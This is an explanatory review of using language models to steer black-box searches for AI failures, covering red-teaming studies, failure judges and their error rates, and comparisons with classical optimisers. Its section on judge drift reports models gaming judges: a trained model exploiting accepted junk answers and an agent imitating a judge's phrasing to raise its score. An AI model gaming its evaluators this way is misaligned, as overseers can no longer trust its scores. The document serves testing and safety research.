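# Using language models to steer the search for failures in black-box AI systems: promise and limits

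## What it means for a language model to steer the search

Black-box testing checks a system through its inputs and outputs alone, without access to its weights, code or training data. Anyone who evaluates an AI product through its public interface is doing black-box testing. *A Survey of Algorithms for Black-Box Safety Validation of Cyber-Physical Systems* (Corso, Moss and colleagues, 2020) also counts a system as a black box when its internals are too complex to reason about. There are always more possible inputs than the tester can run, so the tester has to choose which ones to try. One recent approach is to have a large language model, the kind of text-predicting system behind chatbots, read the results so far and propose the next test.

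A camera system that warns an aircraft of other aircraft nearby might work on a clear summer afternoon, but a tester may not know whether it also works at twilight over snowy mountains under broken cloud. In *AutoODD*, Martin, Patrikar and Scherer (2025) audited a detector of this sort and described each scene by five categories: three times of day, four levels of cloud cover, six backgrounds, four seasons and five kinds of weather, which together give 1,440 possible scenes. A tester who can test only a hundred of them has to choose which ones.

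### The loop

Number the tests 1, 2, 3 and so on, and let Hₜ₋₁ stand for the history before test t: every description tried so far, each with its outcome. One round of the search then runs

Hₜ₋₁ → wₜ → xₜ → oₜ → yₜ → Hₜ

The search controller reads the history and picks a test description wₜ, for instance "twilight, broken cloud, tall mountains, winter with snow, no precipitation". A test generator C turns the description into an input the system accepts, xₜ = C(wₜ), which for the detector means image frames. The system under test, M, returns an output oₜ = M(xₜ), here a list of the objects it is tracking. A failure check J takes the input and output and returns yₜ = 1 for a failure and 0 for a pass. The loop adds the result to the history and repeats until the test budget, measured in queries, hours or money, runs out.

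Chen, Tan and colleagues (2026) write the same loop more compactly in *A Closer Look at Agentic BBO*, with a single function f that takes a candidate and returns a score. Testers have reason to keep the steps separate, because an apparent failure of the detector may be a fault of the check or of the generator, which may have drawn an aircraft nobody could see. The generator may also be random, so the same description can yield a different image each time, and one passed test does not show that the detector will pass on every image from that description.

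Many searches replace the pass-or-fail outcome with a graded score sₜ that rises as the system comes closer to failing. For collision avoidance, Corso and colleagues give miss distance, the closest approach between two vehicles, as a common choice. The score lets the controller tell a near miss from a comfortable pass. If it saw only pass or fail, a run of passes would show where failures are absent but give little hint of where to search next.

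### Four jobs for a language model

A language model steers the search when it does the controller's job. It can also serve as the generator, which writes the question or draws the scene; as the judge inside the failure check; or as the summariser, which turns a finished history into a finding such as "misses aircraft over mountains in low light". Descriptions of "LLM-based testing" tend not to distinguish these roles. In the aircraft audit, a language model picks most of the scenes and summarises the results, while GPT-4o makes the images. *STELLAR* (Sorokin, Vasilev and colleagues, 2026) uses language models to write test sentences and judge the replies, but an evolutionary algorithm decides what to test, so even if the system finds more failures than its rivals, that is not evidence that language models steer well.

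Misplaced credit of this kind is hard to detect from a headline result. Chen and colleagues note that, for optimisation agents in general, end-to-end performance does not show whether a difference comes from the agent's design, the task or the evaluation setup. Researchers can separate these causes by changing one component at a time. *CART* (2026) keeps one target model fixed and runs a search for every pairing of seven test-writing models with seven judges, 49 searches in all. But each judge's scores guide later tests, so changing the judge also changes the tests. *CART* therefore adds a comparison in which the judges assess fixed evidence.

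*TreeTeaming* (2026), which attacks models that read both images and text, separates the component that plans attack strategies from the one that carries them out. Using a stronger model for either component raised the success rate, but the gain was substantially larger for the one that carries out the attacks. If both had been upgraded at once, the gain could have been wrongly credited to better planning.

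### Controllers that need no language model

Four older methods can fill the controller's place, and they are the baselines against which a language model has to justify its cost.

Random sampling ignores the history. It draws each description from a fixed distribution, either uniform over the defined tests or matched to how often each kind of input occurs in real use (the operating distribution). Suppose 14 of the 1,440 scenes, about 1%, make the detector fail every time. A random search without repeats reaches its first failure after 96 tests on average, and its last after about 1,345. Corso and colleagues warn that when failures are much rarer than this, random search becomes inefficient or even intractable. However, the share of its tests that fail is an unbiased estimate of the failure rate under the distribution it samples from. Steered searches lose this property unless someone reweights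 their results.

Exhaustive combination tests every scene, so it finds every failure that the descriptions can express and the tests reliably trigger. This is feasible for 1,440 scenes if each test is quick, but the count multiplies with every new category. Sorokin and colleagues calculate that eight features with five values each give over 390,000 combinations, which would take more than 20 days at five seconds a test. Pairwise testing is the usual compromise. It uses a small set of tests, called a covering array, in which every pair of values from different categories occurs together at least once. The aircraft categories contain 191 such pairs, and each test covers ten of them. The set needs at least 30 tests, because background and weather alone have 6 × 5 pairings, but it need not be much larger. The justification is empirical. *Combinatorial Methods for Trust and Assurance*, from the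 US standards institute NIST, reports that one or two parameters cause most software failures and that nearly all failures involve at most six. The underlying studies date from 1999 to 2004 and concern conventional software. For neural networks the same pattern is an assumption, and *TestifAI* (2026) presents it as one. A detector that fails only when snow, mountains and twilight coincide could pass every test in a pairwise set.

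Evolutionary search keeps a population of tests and breeds new ones from those that came closest to a failure. Sorokin and colleagues illustrate the two breeding operations with requests to an in-car assistant that recommends places to go. Crossover takes (restaurant, Italian, rating 4) and (bar, German, rating 5) and swaps the cuisines, giving (restaurant, German, rating 4) and (bar, Italian, rating 5). Mutation changes a single test at random, so the first request might become (bakery, French, rating 4). The best-scoring tests survive into the next round. The method assumes that features of a near miss can also bring other tests close to failure. It is largely heuristic and isn't guaranteed to converge, as Corso and colleagues note, though it can work well in very large input spaces. It also needs a graded score, because a pass/fail result can't show which tests came closest to failure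 when they all pass.

Bayesian optimisation fits a surrogate model to the past tests, a statistical model that predicts the score of an untried test and attaches an uncertainty to the prediction. The usual surrogate is a Gaussian process. It starts from a prior mean μ₀ and a kernel k(w, w′), a function that sets how strongly the scores of two tests should correlate, with higher values for tests that lie closer together. Write W for the tests already run and S for their scores. In the noise-free case set out by Frazier (2018), in *A Tutorial on Bayesian Optimization*, the prediction for a new test w is a normal distribution with

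mean μ(w) = μ₀(w) + k(w, W) k(W, W)⁻¹ (S − μ₀(W))

variance σ²(w) = k(w, w) − k(w, W) k(W, W)⁻¹ k(W, w)

The formulas are easier to read with only one past test. If the prior mean is 0, the prior variance is 1, and the past test has score s and correlation ρ with the new one, the predicted score is ρs, with variance 1 − ρ². When the two tests are similar (ρ = 0.9), the prediction is 0.9s and the variance falls to 0.19. When they are very different (ρ = 0.1), the variance is 0.99, almost unchanged from the prior.

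An acquisition rule then decides which test to run. The most common is expected improvement, EI(w) = E[max(s(w) − s⁺, 0)], where s⁺ is the best score so far. This is the average amount by which the new test would beat s⁺, counting a shortfall as zero. If s⁺ is 0.60, a scene with a predicted score of 0.55 and a standard deviation of 0.05 has an expected improvement of about 0.004. A scene with a predicted score of 0.40 and a standard deviation of 0.30 has about 0.045, so it is tested first. The rule therefore favors both scenes where the system is predicted to do badly and scenes where little is known. Frazier says the method is best suited to continuous inputs with fewer than about 20 dimensions, and to evaluations so demanding that only a few hundred can be run. Text and categories are harder to handle, because someone has to define how similar "fog" is to "heavy rain". A common solution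 is a text embedding, a list of numbers that places phrases of similar meaning near each other.

None of these four methods contains any information about fog, apart from whatever such an embedding encodes. They treat it as a label, and only test results can show that it matters. A language model has prior knowledge of fog, low contrast and distant aircraft from its training text, so it can propose a sensible first test before any tests have been run, and it can recognize and name a pattern in a series of failures. Martin and colleagues observe that it lacks the quantitative record of coverage and the uncertainty estimates that a Gaussian process supplies. The two can be combined. In some recent systems, the language model acts as an agent that chooses its own steps between tests, which may include consulting such a surrogate.

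### One failure or many

Optimisation methods look for the best point, which in testing means the worst failure. Corso and colleagues distinguish three goals: finding any failure, finding the failure most likely to occur in use, and estimating the probability of failure. But someone who has to repair the system usually wants a list of different failures. *Failure Probability Estimation for Black-Box Autonomous Systems using State-Dependent Importance Sampling Proposals* (2024) notes that methods built to find individual failures tend to converge on one and leave the rest of the space unexplored.

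Suppose the detector has two unrelated weaknesses, snow-covered mountains and sunset glare over tall buildings. A steered search that finds the first weakness at test 20 and then spends 80 tests on variations of it might report 60 failures. A random search might report three, spread over both weaknesses. The steered search found twenty times as many failures but half as many failure types, where a failure type is a group of failures with a common cause or a pattern one can describe.

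A controller can counter this by lowering the scores of tests that resemble failures it has already found. The tester can also track coverage, the share of the defined test space that the search has reached. For continuous spaces, one measure in Corso and colleagues' survey is the radius of the largest ball that contains no test. A repair team would rather know what share of the failure types the search has found, but measuring that requires a full list of the types, which doesn't exist for a real black-box system.

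### Early work, 2022 to 2023

The first language models used to test other AI systems did fairly little to steer the search. The systems they attacked are long obsolete and the reported numbers are out of date, but the same designs still appear in current work.

*Red Teaming Language Models with Language Models* (Perez, Huang et al., 2022) used DeepMind's 280-billion-parameter model Gopher to write questions for a chatbot built on the same model. ("Red teaming" means attacking a system to find its faults.) A smaller classifier then checked the exchanges for offensive replies. Half a million questions produced 18,444 offensive replies, a rate of 3.7%. This search was not steered, because Gopher generated each question independently from the same short prompt.

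The variants added feedback. One placed earlier questions in the prompt as examples, favouring those that had drawn offensive replies. Another used reinforcement learning, which adjusts the generator's weights to raise the classifier's score. In its most aggressive setting, this generator drew an offensive reply more than 40% of the time, but 78% of its questions contained the word "invisible", such as asking what the chatbot would do if it were invisible, despite a penalty meant to stop the generator from collapsing onto one question. The method drew over ten times as many offensive replies per query as the plain run, but gave a much poorer survey of the chatbot's faults. *GPT-Red* (2026) continues this approach by training an attacking model at scale against other models.

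In *Adaptive Testing and Debugging of NLP Models*, Ribeiro and Lundberg (2022) split the controller's job between a person and a model. Their tool, AdaTest, puts about seven existing tests into a prompt for GPT-3, samples 25 to 150 new ones, runs them all, and shows the user the few with the highest failure scores. The user keeps the valid ones, sorts them into topics and picks the topic to pursue. The search relies heavily on graded scores, which show which tests come closer to failing. In one session, a sentiment classifier's confidence that a complaint was positive rose from 0 for "This is not good" to 0.94 for "I didn't think the eggs were very good", with tests in between scoring 0.28 and 0.6.

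Ten experts found about five times as many failures per minute with AdaTest as with CheckList, an existing tool for writing tests by hand. CheckList did better in only one of 80 pairings of user and task, by a single test. Twenty-four people with no technical background found about ten times as many with AdaTest as with an interactive interface where they wrote the tests themselves. The second comparison is weaker because participants always used AdaTest after they had practised with the other interface. Neither study separates the model's contribution from that of the sorting and the person's choices.

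Gao, Ilharco and colleagues (2022), in *Adaptive Testing of Computer Vision Models*, applied the idea to images, retrieving pictures that match a description for the user to label. A follow-up, *Collaborative Development of NLP Models* (2023), took a model that had been debugged with AdaTest until new failures became hard to find, and quickly found about five more sub-categories of bugs for each concept it examined. Difficulty finding new failures is therefore not a reliable sign that the search can stop.

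*Query-Efficient Black-Box Red Teaming via Bayesian Optimization* (Lee, Lee and colleagues, 2023) uses a Gaussian process as the controller. The method starts from a fixed pool of up to a million candidate inputs, taken from dialogue datasets or written beforehand by a language model. It fits the process to sentence embeddings of the inputs already tried, then tests the inputs with the highest expected improvement in s(w) − λg(w). Here g measures word overlap with the failures found so far, and λ, which adapts during the run, sets how heavily that overlap is penalized. The table gives the percentage of 20,000 queries that drew an offensive reply from the chatbot BlenderBot-3B.

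| Pool of inputs | Random | Bayesian | Most offensive inputs first | Bayesian, also given input offensiveness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Written by Bloom (language model) | 0.8 | 10.3 | 7.8 | 12.4 |
| Written by OPT-66B (language model) | 4.2 | 11.4 | 41.5 | 52.5 |
| ConvAI2 (dialogues) | 1.1 | 4.3 | 4.8 | 4.8 |
| Empathetic Dialogues | 2.8 | 7.0 | 6.5 | 7.2 |
| Bot Adversarial Dialogue | 25.2 | 50.2 | 57.2 | 57.5 |

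The Bayesian search beats random sampling on all five pools, by a factor of two to thirteen. The third column shows a simpler method that scores every input in the pool for its own offensiveness, without querying the chatbot, and then sends the most offensive ones. This method beats the plain Bayesian search on three of the five pools. When the Gaussian process also uses these scores, the Bayesian search leads clearly on the two pools that language models wrote and barely on the other three. Letting the search replace a few words in the inputs brought a larger gain, raising the rate on the Bloom pool to 39.1%. Martin and colleagues later applied a Gaussian process over text embeddings to aircraft scenes instead of chatbot prompts, and let a language model make most of the choices.

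## Defining the tests and the check for failure

Before a controller can choose a test, someone has to decide what form test descriptions take. The aircraft audit used a fixed list of categories and permitted values. Researchers who test driving systems often use a simulator language, a small programming language in which each program describes a scene that a simulator can run. Chatbot testers mostly use free text, so any sentence can be a test.

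### A list, a language or free text

A closed list of scenes lets the tester measure how much has been covered. With 1,440 possible scenes, 100 tests cover 7% of them, a random baseline can draw from the same set, and the tester can name the scenes nobody has tried. But no search can find failures in scenes the list leaves out. Parashar and Fan (2026), in *Scenario Generation for Testing of Autonomous Driving Systems Using Real-World Failure Records*, give the example of a standard test in which a car brakes in front of the tested car. The test varies only the speeds of the two cars, so it cannot reveal that roadworks make a crash more likely.

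Writing tests in a simulator language makes them harder to count, but it lets software check a scene before running it. Safa, Jiang and Zheng (2026), in *An LLM-driven Scenario Generation Pipeline Using an Extended Scenic DSL*, built their language on Scenic, which accepts ranges as well as fixed numbers. Each scene has four parts: the environment, the road network, the vehicles and the relevant traffic rules. A grammar defines what each part can contain. For example, another vehicle's heading can be the same direction, the opposite direction, from the left or from the right. Safa and colleagues note that language models often produce syntax errors or self-contradictory scenes when asked to write simulator code directly, and the grammar catches the malformed scenes. But the tester can only count programs, because a single program with a speed range of 8 to 12 metres per second covers infinitely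 many scenes.

Free text leaves the most room for novel tests. The half-million questions that Perez and colleagues generated with Gopher could expose faults that nobody had thought to list. But nobody can say what share of all possible questions they covered, and a person or another model has to decide whether each one makes sense. Some systems combine free text with a more structured form. STELLAR searches over a fixed set of features, and a language model turns the selected features into a sentence.

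### Attributes from failure records

*Generative AI for Testing of Autonomous Driving Systems* (Song, Ye and colleagues, 2025) describes three sources of driving scenarios: expert knowledge, recorded data, and algorithms that search a predefined space. Crash records are a useful kind of recorded data because every entry is already a failure.

Parashar and Fan started with 2,295 crashes of automated vehicles reported to the US road safety agency NHTSA. They removed those with redacted descriptions, which left 1,911. They then kept only crashes in which both vehicles were going straight, turning left or turning right, because their simulator could easily reproduce these movements. This removed 88% of the remaining crashes and left 235. A search over the attributes drawn from these crashes will therefore never test a reversing car.

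The attributes are road type, roadworks, and the movement of each vehicle. Parashar and Fan count 25 permissible combinations, 14 of which appeared in the records. One combination accounts for 104 of the 235 crashes: two vehicles going straight through an intersection without roadworks. Only nine crashes involved roadworks. The 11 combinations with no recorded crash may be safe, or vehicles may rarely have encountered them.

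To build a small test suite, they sorted the crashes into 20 clusters and generated one scene for each. GPT-5.2 rewrote a crash description to suit the simulator, turned it into scene settings, and adjusted the settings after a trial run to bring the vehicles closer together. The vehicles came closer in 14 of the 16 scenes it adjusted. One cluster's records contained no useful detail, so the model invented a plausible crash, which means not every scene reconstructs a real event.

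Safa and colleagues used a different NHTSA database, whose reports include a sketch of the crash. They gave GPT-4o mini the sketch, the written summary and the relevant traffic rules, and had it draft a scene in the extended Scenic language. They then prompted the model to check every field against the report and revise the draft. Software then filled in a template for one of four road shapes. In 50 cases that people had also written out by hand, the environment and road fields were all correct, and the vehicle and traffic-rule fields were 97% to 98% correct. Ambiguous arrows in police sketches and vague legal wording caused most of the errors.

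These figures measure only the drafted description, and the template adds further details. If a report omits the other vehicle's heading, the pipeline sets it to the opposite direction, which Safa and colleagues call the highest-risk configuration. A vague report can therefore produce a more dangerous scene than the evidence supports. In one T-junction scene, the pipeline also reproduced a reported brake failure that forced a vehicle into the junction. A violation in that scene shows that the pipeline rebuilt the crash, but it is weak evidence of a fault in the driving software.

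### Inputs that do not match their description

A failure counts against the system under test only if the input matched its description, the task was possible, and the failure check correctly judged the response.

Of Parashar and Fan's 20 scenes, 17 matched their description on every attribute. In two, the other vehicle moved in the wrong direction, and one contained roadworks that should not have been there. The scene with roadworks was one of four in which the car crashed before any adjustment. The tested driving policy often hit traffic cones, so the roadworks may well have caused the crash. A tester who trusted the description would have wrongly recorded the crash as a failure on an open highway.

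Generated images can go wrong in the same way. *DILLEMA* (2025) uses language models and image generators to alter existing test pictures, and human raters checked whether the label still applied. In a random sample of 300 pictures for an image classifier, only one no longer matched its label. For driving scenes, the raters found that the alteration preserved vehicles in every case and roads in 98.9%, but pedestrians in only 84.6%. The pedestrian figure is very uncertain because it rests on 13 usable questions. *HyperNet-Adaptation for Diffusion-Based Test Case Generation* (2026) also asks raters how realistic each picture looks and records how often they cannot decide whether the label still holds, since an ambiguous picture is a poor test.

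Even a low mismatch rate matters when failures are rare. Suppose one picture in 300 doesn't match its label and the check counts a failure on every one of those, while the system truly fails on 1% of the valid pictures. A quarter of the reported failures then come from the generator. A steered search can make this worse, because it seeks out whatever produces reported failures.

### Impossible tasks

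If a delivery robot never reaches the storage room, it may be planning badly, or a pallet may be blocking every route. *Uncovering Systemic and Environment Errors in Autonomous Systems Using Differential Testing* (Mehta, Anand and colleagues, 2025) presents AIProbe, a tool that distinguishes these causes using differential testing, which means giving the same input to two independent systems and comparing the results.

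AIProbe first generates varied environments using Latin hypercube sampling, which divides the range of each attribute into equal intervals and samples from all of them. Within each environment it sets tasks, each with a start and a goal. A planner that does not use the agent's model then looks for a solution by trying sequences of the agent's actions in the simulator. If it finds none, an exhaustive search checks that the task is impossible. When the agent fails a task, AIProbe attributes the failure to the agent if the planner can solve the task, and to the environment if no solution exists.

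The table gives average counts for 10,000 generated tests. The last column is for an agent that the researchers impaired by hiding part of the situation from it.

| Domain | Impossible tasks | Standard agent's failures on possible tasks | Impaired agent's failures on possible tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu (aircraft collision avoidance) | 25 | 263 | 120 |
| Cooperative navigation | 48 | 98 | 4,688 |
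| Flappy Bird | 933 | 268 | 833 |
| Lava | 6,815 | 0 | 2,138 |

In Lava, an agent has to cross a grid without stepping on lava tiles. The standard agent failed 68% of the tests, and every task it failed was impossible. Without the planner, a tester would have reported thousands of failures by an agent with no detected fault. In ACAS Xu, the impaired agent surprisingly made fewer errors than the standard one. Mehta and colleagues found that it flew faster and so avoided some collisions. The paper's totals for ACAS Xu differ from table to table, so those counts are less reliable than those for Lava.

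They also asked GPT-4o to write 10,000 tests that the agent would probably fail. In Lava, the standard agent failed 8,793 of them, compared with 6,815 of the sampled tests. The agent had failed only impossible tasks in the sampled set, so most of GPT-4o's tests were probably impossible too. A language model asked to find failures can therefore meet the request by writing tests that no agent could pass. In Flappy Bird, GPT-4o's tests produced 7,885 failures and covered 62% of the state space, while sampling produced about 1,240 failures and covered 99.9%.

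The method needs a simulator that gives the same result every time it runs the same test. In a walking-robot simulator that lacked this property, AIProbe counted about 7,880 failures in 10,000 tests but could not attribute any of them. In Flappy Bird, the planner ran out of time on about 7,700 tests. The planner can return to a point before a crash and try again, so "possible" means possible with hindsight. Driving researchers make a related distinction between avoidable and unavoidable collisions.

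### How often judges err

Suppose a search runs 1,000 tests, of which 20 are true failures. The judge catches 90% of these (18) and wrongly flags 3% of the other 980 (about 29). Only 18 of the 47 reported failures, or 38%, are real. Yet the judge's verdict is correct on 97% of the tests, slightly below the 98% it would get by marking every test as a pass.

*Agentic Security* (2026) gives the general formula for precision, the share of flagged responses that are true failures:

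precision = πη / (πη + (1 − π)φ)

Here π is the share of tests that truly fail, η is the share of true failures that the judge catches, and φ is the share of passing tests that it wrongly flags. For the pattern-matching checks that most red-teaming tools use by default, the paper estimates η at about 0.9 and φ at about 0.3. At those rates, the search above would report 312 failures, of which 6% would be real. In one run the paper describes, most of the reported failures were refusals that quoted the harmful phrase.

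In *What Counts as Attack Success?*, Wan, Alvarado Garcia and colleagues (2026) applied eight failure checks to the same 1,040 responses that two older chatbots gave to attacks. A human annotator judged 48 of the attacks successful. The precision figures are calculated from the published counts.

| Failure check | Successes caught (of 48) | False alarms (of 992) | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Matching of refusal phrases | 41 | 27 | 60% |
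| Llama Guard 3 | 45 | 20 | 69% |
| HarmBench classifier | 27 | 6 | 82% |
| OpenAI Moderation | 13 | 45 | 22% |
| GPT-4o, scale, no criteria | 32 | 16 | 67% |
| GPT-4o, safe/unsafe, no criteria | 38 | 12 | 76% |
| GPT-4o, scale, with criteria | 41 | 24 | 63% |
| GPT-4o, yes/no, with criteria | 39 | 8 | 83% |

The phrase matcher's error rates are close to those in the worked example. Its precision is higher mainly because successful attacks made up 4.6% of the responses instead of 2%. Some of the disagreement is about definitions. When a chatbot answered a request for fake news with an absurd story about pirates, two checks flagged it as violent and two others classified it as parody. Other disagreements come from clear errors, such as OpenAI Moderation flagging refusals that mention bombs. The labels come from one annotator. GPT-4o is also no longer a leading model, so current judges may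 do better.

A judge's precision, the share of its "unsafe" labels that are correct, does not carry over from a sample full of failures to a search where they are rare. In *ARES* (2026), which uses a judge to guide an adaptive search, human raters agreed with 96% of the judge's "unsafe" labels in a random sample of 100 responses. *Safe in the Future, Dangerous in the Past* (2025) reports a precision of 94.4% on 270 responses, but its counts imply that about 195 of them were unsafe. The judge wrongly flagged 10 of the remaining 75 or so, about 13%, and missed a similar share of the unsafe ones. With the same error rates, precision would be about 12% in a search where only 2% of tests truly fail.

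### Why the search drifts towards the judge's mistakes

The controller never sees the true outcome, only the verdict. If tests of type w truly fail with probability p(w), the judge flags them with probability

r(w) = p(w)η(w) + (1 − p(w))φ(w)

and a controller that seeks failures looks for high r, not high p. Suppose 30% of tests on one topic truly fail, and the judge has the error rates of the worked example. It flags 29% of them. On another topic the chatbot always refuses, but it quotes the request, and the judge mistakes half of these refusals for failures. The controller will learn to prefer the second topic, where every reported failure is false. The judge may still have had a false-alarm rate of 3% when someone validated it, if such refusals were rare in the validation sample.

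In *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026) studied this kind of drift by training a small language model on mathematics problems with a judge's verdict as the only reward. Some judges accept a lone "{" or the words "Thought process:" as a correct answer. Before training, the researchers multiplied how often the model produced each of 14 such patterns by how often the judge accepted it. The model learned to exploit the judge in 12 of the 36 main runs, and each time it began with the pattern that had the highest product. The judge's acceptance rate alone predicted the first pattern in only six of the 12.

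Exploitation occurred only on hard problems, where correct answers seldom earned a reward. A search for rare failures is similar, because few true failures compete with the false ones. The comparison is limited, though, because Lyu and colleagues had to plant the patterns in the model, which hardly ever produced them on its own. The model then collected 234 to 804 rewards for a pattern before exploitation set in, and a controller that only reads its test history may drift at a different speed. Still, drift doesn't require training. *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (2026) describes an agent that raised its score by imitating the judge's phrasing, while its real precision at finding defects stayed the same.

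Unsteered sampling can also exploit a judge's errors if the tester counts an attack as successful after a single flag. If the judge wrongly flags 3% of harmless responses and its errors are independent, it will flag at least one of 100 harmless responses 95% of the time. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) examined an attack that tries up to 10,000 variations of a request. In one comparison, this attack had the highest success rate before the researchers corrected for the judge's precision and the lowest afterward.

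### What a second check or a human sample adds

Suppose a second judge with the same error rates checks the 47 reported failures. If its mistakes are independent of the first judge's, it keeps about 16 of the 18 real failures and only one of the 29 false ones. If it instead repeats half of the first judge's false alarms, it keeps about 15 false ones, and barely half of the reports it keeps are real failures.

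Language-model judges share mistakes. *A Coin Flip for Safety* compared four judges with human labels on responses that another judge had already flagged, which are the cases a second check would receive. On one chatbot's responses, the chance that the judge JailJudge scored a harmful response above a harmless one ranged from 48% to 64%, depending on the attack. Guessing would give 50%. On some requests, the judges agreed almost unanimously on the wrong answer. When all the other judges were wrong, the remaining judge's accuracy fell to as low as 17%.

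A second check can nevertheless improve on crude rules. In *When Scanners Lie*, Erez, Hofman and colleagues (2026) studied Garak, a widely used tool that attacks chatbots and counts the successes. They compared its built-in checks, mostly pattern rules, with a language-model judge, using a separate verifier model as the reference. The built-in checks and the judge disagreed on more than 5% of responses in 22 of 25 attack categories. In those 22 categories, the judge agreed with the verifier 89% of the time, compared with 72% for the built-in checks, though the built-in checks were more accurate in four of them. A majority vote of three judges did slightly worse than the best single judge. The verifier agreed with a human on 93% of 200 responses, with ten false alarms and four misses. Using the judge throughout added $5.25 to the cost of a scan.

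The second check is more likely to be independent if it works differently from the first, as AIProbe's planner does. The tester should also keep the second check's verdicts out of the controller's reward, or the search may drift towards cases that both checks misjudge.

A tester can measure the judge's precision directly by checking the failures it reports. One person can read all of them if there are 47, but if there are 5,000, the tester can label a random sample of 100. If 38 of those are real, the estimated precision is 38%, give or take about ten percentage points, which means roughly 1,400 to 2,400 of the 5,000 are real failures. Because drift can lower precision as the search goes on, the sample should include late tests as well as early ones.

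Labelling only the flagged responses does not show which failures the judge missed. In the worked example it missed two among 953 passes, and a random sample of 100 passes would include at least one of them only about a fifth of the time. People also disagree about what counts as a failure. The two safety experts who labelled responses for *Safe in the Future, Dangerous in the Past* reached a Cohen's kappa of 0.69, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance. Wan and colleagues therefore recommend that testers write down what they mean by harm before they choose a judge, and then check the judge against a small labelled sample.

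## Deciding whether the language model should steer

Once the tests and the failure check exist, something has to choose which test to run next. The clearest evidence on whether a language model should do this comes from optimisation, where researchers have given language models and classical controllers the same task and the same number of trials. Optimisation and testing both involve repeatedly choosing what to try next, but the results do not transfer directly because an optimiser looks for one best score, while a tester wants a list of failures.

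The argument for using a language model is that it has prior knowledge, so it can name twilight and snow as hard conditions for a camera before the first test. Harris and Slivkins (2025), in *Should You Use Your Large Language Model to Explore or Exploit?*, tested this ability separately from the rest of the search. Their models helped with exploring (choosing what to try) when there were very many options with meaningful names. At exploiting (using past results to pick the best option), every model did worse than a simple linear regression, even where the true relationship was not linear. Those models are now almost two years old, but newer work also finds that language models make good first guesses and use results poorly.

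### Fixed weights and fitted states

The argument against the language model is that its weights stay the same throughout the search. Redko, Ivanova and colleagues (2026), in *Prior Knowledge or Search?*, express this as two update rules. Write w for a candidate and s for its score, as before. A classical optimiser carries a set of parameters θ from step to step:

wₜ₊₁ = q(θₜ)

θₜ₊₁ = U(θₜ, wₜ₊₁, sₜ₊₁)

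A language model carries a text c:

wₜ₊₁ = q(θ, cₜ)

cₜ₊₁ = A(cₜ, wₜ₊₁, sₜ₊₁)

In both pairs, q generates the next candidate from the information the method currently holds. In the first pair, θₜ might be the mean and uncertainty of a Gaussian process, which starts with no information about the task and is refitted by the rule U after every result. In the second pair, θ is the model's weights and has no subscript because they never change. Instead, the software around the model, A, adds each result to the text.

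Suppose the aircraft detector fails ten times in clear midday scenes. A Gaussian process raises its predictions of failure for similar scenes by an amount that its formulas determine. A language model receives the failures as ten more lines of text, and whether they outweigh its tendency to rate clear midday scenes as easy depends on its training.

A Gaussian process and a language model differ less than their equations suggest, because a Gaussian process with a fixed kernel is also a fixed function of the history. It takes the past tests and scores and returns a prediction. In principle, a language model could do an equally good calculation on the same history, so the experiments have to show whether it does. A model that can run code could also write a program that fits a surrogate to the results, then use the surrogate's predictions.

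### Narrow searches on unnamed functions

Redko and colleagues gave three language models an optimisation task, describing only the permitted range of each input. At each of 50 steps, the model received its earlier proposals with their scores and returned a new one. The main comparison was with CMA-ES, which samples candidates from a normal distribution and then moves, resizes and stretches the distribution towards those that scored well. The table gives averages over the three models. "Reach" is the size of a ball around the centre of all the points tried, just large enough to contain them all, as a share of the search space.

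| Tasks | Language model wins | CMA-ES wins | Reach, language model | Reach, CMA-ES |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 two-dimensional functions with many minima | 82 | 18 | 35% | 45% |
| 100 physical systems, two parameters | 40 | 60 | 22% | 71% |
| 48 two-dimensional benchmark functions | 26 | 22 | 26% | 37% |
| 48 five-dimensional benchmark functions | 13 | 35 | 20% | 41% |

The language models searched greedily. Once they found a promising point, they moved on from it in small steps, in nearly the same direction. Their paths had an average straightness between 0.53 and 0.68, compared with 0.11 to 0.18 for CMA-ES, on a scale where a straight line scores 1 and a random walk about 0.14.

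Greedy search works well on the first set of tasks, partly because of how Redko and colleagues built them. The score to minimise is the absolute value of a random formula, |F(x, y)|. Wherever F changes sign, the score is zero along a whole curve, so a search that moves steadily downhill has a good chance of reaching it. In the physical tasks, the optimiser has to infer two hidden parameters of a spring, a pendulum or a circuit from how well the predicted curve fits. The best point is isolated, and a search that commits to the wrong region early does not recover.

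The habit was directly visible in a separate probe, where the researchers gave each model ten random points with their scores and asked for five more. The next proposal was always closest to the best point so far, even when they told the model to optimise like Bayesian optimisation. More trials did not help. On the five-dimensional functions, DeepSeek-V3.2 lost to CMA-ES by 12 to 36 after 50 trials and by 5 to 43 after 100.

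The same paper also tests the models on a task where they do have relevant knowledge, writing kernels, which are small programs that run on graphics chips. Over five rounds of feedback, the share of kernels that compiled and gave correct results generally rose in CUDA, the common language for this, but fell in TVM IR, a much rarer one. On the harder set of problems with small input sizes, gpt-oss-120b's share of correct kernels rose from 33% to 44% in CUDA and fell from 65% to 35% in TVM IR. The two tasks are also posed differently, as Redko and colleagues point out, so familiarity with the language may not be the only cause. Still, if a tester's scenes are programs in a niche simulator language, the model may read that simulator's error messages less well than it reads English.

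### Centaur and the tuning of a small language model

Describing the task does not necessarily solve the problem. *Can LLMs Beat Classical Hyperparameter Optimization Algorithms?* (Ferreira, Wobbe and colleagues, 2026) compared nine methods for tuning how a small language model with about 50 million parameters is trained. The methods chose 14 settings, such as the depth of the network, the batch size and several learning rates. Each trial trained the network for five minutes and measured how many bits it needed to encode each byte of unseen text, where lower is better. Every method had 24 hours of training time on one graphics chip and ran three times. The time that language models spent choosing settings did not count toward the 24 hours.

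Four of the nine methods were classical: random search, CMA-ES, SMAC (which uses a random forest as its surrogate) and TPE (which estimates where good and bad past trials lie and tries points where the good ones are relatively dense). Four others relied on a language model. Two of these were versions of LLAMBO, which replaces the surrogate with a language model. Another asked the model for the 14 values directly, and the last let it rewrite the training code. The ninth method, Centaur, combines CMA-ES with a language model. All the language-model methods in the table use Qwen3.5-27B.

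| Method | Best score (lower is better) | Trials that ran out of memory |
|---|---|---|
| Centaur | 0.9763 | 15% |
| TPE | 0.9768 | 11% |
| SMAC | 0.9778 | 36% |
| CMA-ES | 0.9785 | 16% |
| Agent that rewrites the code | 0.9814 | 12% |
| LLAMBO, original design | 0.9862 | 48% |
| Random search | 0.9873 | 56% |
| LLAMBO, later version | 0.9882 | 61% |
| Agent that chooses the 14 settings | 0.9904 | 1% |

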